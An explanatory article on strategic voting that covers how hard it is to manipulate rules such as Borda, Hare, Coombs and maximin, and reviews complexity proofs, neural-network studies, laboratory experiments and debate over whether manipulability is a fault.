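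In the four-voter election from the exhaustive search, the first voter ranks A>B>C>D, and C wins under Borda if she votes sincerely. The other three ballots give A four points, B five, C seven and D two. She wants to know whether she can make B the sole winner.

1. B goes first and reaches eight points.
2. Second place is worth two points. C would reach nine there, but A would reach only six, so A goes second.
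3. Third place is worth one point. C would tie with B on eight, so D goes third.
4. C goes last and stays on seven.

So she can elect B by voting B>A>D>C. The same steps show that she can't make A the sole winner, because A can reach only seven points and C already has seven.

The method works if the highest score wins and ranking a candidate above more of the others never lowers that candidate's score. Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland meet these conditions, and so does any weighted sum of their scores. The voter needs at most m² score calculations for m candidates, or 400 for 20. Hare and Coombs don't meet the conditions, because a candidate's survival depends on the order in which the others are eliminated.

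### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as m². Trying all m! rankings of the m candidates isn't fast in this sense, since m! eventually outgrows any fixed power of m.

Manipulation is one of many problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. A strategist can check a false ballot by recounting the votes. Theorists call the class of such problems NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe none exists.

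The usual proof of NP-hardness is a reduction, which rewrites every case of a known hard problem as a case of the new one. Bartholdi and colleagues did this for second-order Copeland, which breaks ties, much as chess federations do, by adding up the scores of the candidates each tied candidate has beaten. Raising a candidate on the ballot can therefore help everyone who beat that candidate, including the manipulator's rivals.

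Their reduction starts from a logic puzzle. It has a list of statements and a list of conditions such as "p is true, or q is true, or r is false". The question is whether the statements can be true or false in some combination that meets every condition. The matching election works like this:

- Each condition becomes a candidate. Each statement becomes two candidates, such as "p true" and "p false". One more candidate, Q, is the one the manipulator wants to elect.
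- The other voters leave "p true" and "p false" exactly level, and likewise for every other statement. They settle all other contests by two votes, so the manipulator's ballot decides only the level ones.
- Q and the condition candidates tie for the most wins. The condition candidate in the example has beaten "p true", "q true" and "r false", and is three tie-break points behind Q. It catches Q only if all three win their remaining contests.

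The variable p counts as true if the candidate "p true" loses to "p false", and the same rule applies to the other variables. A condition candidate then stays behind Q exactly when at least one part of its condition holds. Q wins alone exactly when the manipulator's ballot corresponds to a solution of the puzzle, so a fast way to find that ballot would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

Few electorates use second-order Copeland, but in 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulating Hare is also NP-hard for a single voter. They believed Hare was the only rule in actual use with this protection.

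Davies and colleagues proved that both versions of Coombs are NP-hard to manipulate. Their reduction starts from a puzzle about choosing groups of three that together cover a set of items. In the election they construct from it, the manipulator's ballot repeatedly decides which of two candidates is eliminated, and each decision corresponds to accepting or rejecting one group. The outcome of the later rounds depends on whether the accepted groups cover every item. Baldwin, Nanson and Ranked Pairs are also NP-hard to manipulate. Elimination rounds often make a rule harder to manipulate, but Davies and colleagues constructed artificial rules for which adding such rounds makes no difference or makes manipulation easier.

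### How hard Hare is in practice

An NP-hard problem can still be easy at realistic sizes. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, describes a method by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang whose running time for Hare grows in proportion to n × 1.62ᵐ. It simulates the count and leaves the manipulator's ballot blank until one vote could save the candidate about to go out. The search then splits in two:

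- She lets the candidate go, and her ballot stays blank.
- She saves the candidate, and her ballot stays with that candidate until a later round eliminates them.

In the second case, the next round can't cause another split. The number of branches for m candidates is therefore at most the number for m − 1 plus the number for m − 2. The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule, and they grow by a factor of about 1.62 at each step. For ten candidates, 1.62ᵐ is about 120, compared with 3.6 million possible rankings. For 20 candidates, it is about 15,000.

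Walsh made the method faster by abandoning any branch in which the chosen candidate is eliminated and stopping at the first success. With 128 candidates and 128 voters under impartial culture, this cut the average time from almost two hours to three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. The work grew by only about 0.8 percent per extra candidate when the number of voters stayed fixed, but by roughly 8 percent per candidate when both numbers rose together from 64 to 128. In the slow cases, which had many voters and many candidates, one voter can hardly ever change the result.

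Working out a manipulation was no harder with real preferences. Walsh sampled from ten scientific teams' rankings of 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and from the votes of a university hiring committee. In an earlier paper, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009), he conjectured that one voter can easily work out how to manipulate Hare, or establish that she can't, in any election with up to about a hundred voters and candidates.

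Worst-case hardness therefore provides very little protection against manipulation. It makes it unlikely that any algorithm can quickly find a manipulation in every election, however many candidates stand, but ordinary elections have too few candidates for this to matter. It is also a poor guide to how easily people will think of a lie. Manipulating Coombs is NP-hard for a single voter, yet when a coalition can manipulate it, Green-Armytage's simple plan nearly always works.

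Computational hardness may matter more when votes carry different weights, as shareholders' votes do. Planning a coalition's weighted ballots is NP-hard under Hare even with only three candidates, but under Coombs without the early stop, there is a fast way to do it for any fixed number of candidates.

### Manipulating with partial information

All these methods assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit tested how well a voter could manipulate with less information. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to choose a ballot for one voter in elections with three to six candidates and five to 21 voters.

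Each network received the voter's utilities for the candidates and one kind of information about the electorate:

- the number of first places for each candidate, or only the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each two-way contest, the margins as well, or only how the margins compare in size
- the candidate or candidates who would win if everyone voted sincerely

Holliday and colleagues trained the networks on elections in which the best ballots were already known. They then measured the networks' average gain over sincere voting, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst outcomes. They compared this gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

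They tested plurality, Hare, Borda, Black, maximin, Nanson and two newer rules, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Split Cycle removes the narrowest win from every majority cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

Plurality and especially Borda remained profitable to manipulate, as did Black, which falls back on Borda. Maximin and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. When voters and candidates had positions on two issues, even the best networks found no profitable way to manipulate maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson. Under the other two models of preferences, the networks learned to manipulate Nanson, although doing so is NP-hard.

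Hare offered an ideal manipulator larger gains than some of the other rules, but the networks usually captured little of them. However, networks that knew only the sincere winners captured 30 to 40 percent of the ideal gain under Hare, compared with little or nothing under maximin and Split Cycle.

Under most rules, knowing who wins each two-way contest was about as useful to a strategist as knowing the margins. Opinion polls usually report only first choices, and with six candidates this information was almost useless except under plurality.

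These results apply to a single strategist on a committee whose other members vote sincerely. They don't cover coalitions, which can often manipulate maximin by burying. Holliday and colleagues also didn't test Copeland or Coombs.

### Polls

Veselova and Karabekyan studied voters who know only the result of a poll that everyone answered sincerely. Such a voter has an incentive to lie if some false ballot would help her in at least one profile that fits the poll and hurt her in none.

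By this definition, less information can mean more manipulation. Suppose plurality breaks ties alphabetically in the 100-voter election. A C>B>A voter who knows the full count has no reason to lie, because switching to B would only create a tie between A and B, which A wins. If she knows only from the poll that A is winning, A and B might already be tied, and then her switch would elect B. Switching can't hurt her, because A is her last choice. The profile therefore counts as manipulable with the poll but not with full information, even though her lie would fail. An index based on polls measures how often voters are tempted to lie, which differs from how often they succeed.

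Voters may also expect others to vote strategically. If voters manipulate only when it is safe regardless of what other manipulators do, many incentives to manipulate disappear. Veselova and Karabekyan prove that when such voters know only the winner, none of them has an incentive to manipulate a positional rule if the electorate is large enough.

### What a strategic vote is worth

A voter deciding whether to vote strategically cares about how likely an insincere ballot is to help and by how much. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, on the Journal of Politics Blog, summarises Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki's estimates of this for plurality and Hare, based on 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. They computed each voter's expected gain from casting her best ballot instead of a sincere one, varying how well voters could predict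 the result and how many others voted strategically.

When voters could predict well and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under Hare. The gap widened when predictions were less precise and strategic voting was more common. But when predictions were precise and other voters were sincere, a larger share of voters could gain under Hare than under plurality, though each gained less.

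Under plurality, each supporter who deserts C makes C look less likely to win and gives the rest more reason to leave. But in the centre-squeeze election used earlier for Hare, six of C's 35 supporters can elect B by putting B first, and the other 29 then gain nothing by joining them.

### Whether people find the right ballot

Dellis and Kröger tested this in a laboratory with 104 participants (*How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, 2024). Each participant voted alongside three computerised voters, whose ballots they could see in advance. Participants earned 40 dollars if their first choice won, 30 for their second, 20 for their third and 10 for their fourth. Everyone voted in the same six situations under Hare and under Borda, after passing a test on each rule. The table gives the percentage of first attempts in each category, and a ballot can fall into more than one.

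| Ballot | Hare | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 35.4 | 49.2 |
| Sincere | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Top two candidates swapped, otherwise sincere | 38.5 | 28.0 |

Only a fifth of the participants' ballots under Hare were sincere, even though they found strategy harder there. Campaigners for Hare often argue that voters will be honest because strategy is too complicated, but many participants simply moved their second choice to the top, as a plurality voter might. Under Hare, participants cast the best strategic ballots almost as often when those ballots weren't the best as when they were, so much of their success may have been luck. Under Borda, they cast such ballots more than twice as often when they were the best as when they weren't.

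In one situation, the computerised voters ranked B>A>C, C>A>B and C>A>B. The sincere ballot, A>B>C, was best under both rules, but only 22 percent of participants cast it under Hare, compared with 55 percent under Borda. Complexity may not be the only reason for the difference, since swapping A and B reduced a participant's expected payment by only 2.50 dollars under Hare, compared with 10 dollars under Borda.

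Other experiments, including Anna Bassi's 2015 study of Borda, which Dellis and Kröger cite, also find that many of the votes are neither sincere nor well chosen. *Replicating "Run-off elections in the laboratory"* (Hausladen, Hu and Levin, 2024) describes a laboratory comparison of plurality and runoff by Laurent Bouton and colleagues. Voters were more often strategic under plurality, but the two systems differed only modestly in who won and how well off voters were.

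### What strategic voting does to the result

Green-Armytage and colleagues stress that their percentages measure how often manipulation is possible. It is harder to determine how often manipulation happens and how much it harms society. They still expect that, other things being equal, rules that can be manipulated more often will be manipulated more often and do more harm.

They also measured how often each rule elects the candidate with the highest total rating when everyone votes sincerely. The table gives both percentages for the three-candidate elections they built from the German Politbarometer survey.

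| Rule | A coalition can manipulate | Sincere ballots elect the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet-Hare hybrids | 2.0 | 95.2 |
| Hare | 2.0 | 94.5 |
| Maximin | 15.4 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 22.5 | 90.3 |
| Coombs | 34.3 | 94.9 |
| Borda | 37.7 | 95.4 |
| Range voting | 81.9 | 100 |

Range voting scores 100 because it by definition elects the candidate with the highest total. Apart from plurality, the ranked rules here differ by less than one percentage point in how often they elect the best-rated candidate, so choosing one that resists manipulation lowers that rate very little. These figures also assume sincere voting, which makes them less reliable for rules under which voters gain by lying.

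Strategic voting can improve or worsen the result, depending on the strategy. In the 100-voter election, compromising under plurality replaces A with B, whom a majority prefers. Burying under Borda replaces B with A, and if both camps bury, C wins. Green-Armytage and colleagues think burying is likely to reduce total utility, while a single case of compromising may raise or lower it. But habitual compromising protects two established parties from any challenger, which can keep out a better candidate and give politicians less reason to perform well. Nobody knows much about the long-run effects of burying, because it doesn't help voters under the common public election rules.

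Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, reviews studies that reach different conclusions about how manipulation affects welfare. Tyler Lu and colleagues put the expected welfare loss from manipulation by coalitions under Borda at 4 percent at most. Ianovski and colleagues compared 15 rules with a single manipulator and found mostly negative effects. Lehtinen, as described earlier, found benefits. Eggers and Nowacki found that strategic voting made outcomes slightly better under plurality and slightly worse under Hare. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures welfare, since rankings alone don't show how much a voter gains or loses.

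### Is manipulability a fault?

Laiho argues that a low manipulability score alone is a weak case for reform. He says reformers should state what is wrong with strategic voting and show that their measure tracks it. Supporters of Hare often dismiss its monotonicity failures as too rare to matter, and he argues that, to be consistent, they should also take rarity into account when they criticise strategic voting under other rules.

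Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees defended manipulation in 2008. They argue that people routinely choose the best option they can get, and that a supporter of C who votes for B because C has no chance is doing the same. They call this "sincere manipulation" and reject the critics' comparison of a false ballot to a lie. They add that strategic voting gives citizens a reason to learn how their electoral system works and what other people want. They also argue that voters should judge elected representatives by how they vote and needn't know what they privately prefer.

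This defence suits compromising much better than burying. An A>B>C voter who submits A>C>B already supports A, so she isn't settling for a realistic option. She ranks C above B only because that ranking will count as a real preference.

Most of the replies Laiho sets out are drawbacks that Conitzer and Walsh list, such as hidden preferences and wasted effort. Dowding and van Hees accept that one of the stronger objections is that strategic voting can backfire. Unequal skill is another problem. Eggers and Nick Vivyan found that richer and older voters are better at strategic voting. An incentive to learn doesn't remove that inequality, because some people have more time and resources for learning.

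These objections call for different measures. If the worry is unequal skill, the relevant measures are how much a well-informed voter can gain and how hard it is to find the right ballot. If the worry is that voters abandon small parties, expected benefit is more relevant than the share of elections in which some coalition could manipulate the result. Measured by expected benefit, Eggers and Nowacki's results give reformers an argument for replacing plurality with Hare, but not for choosing Hare over Copeland or maximin, which the study didn't test.
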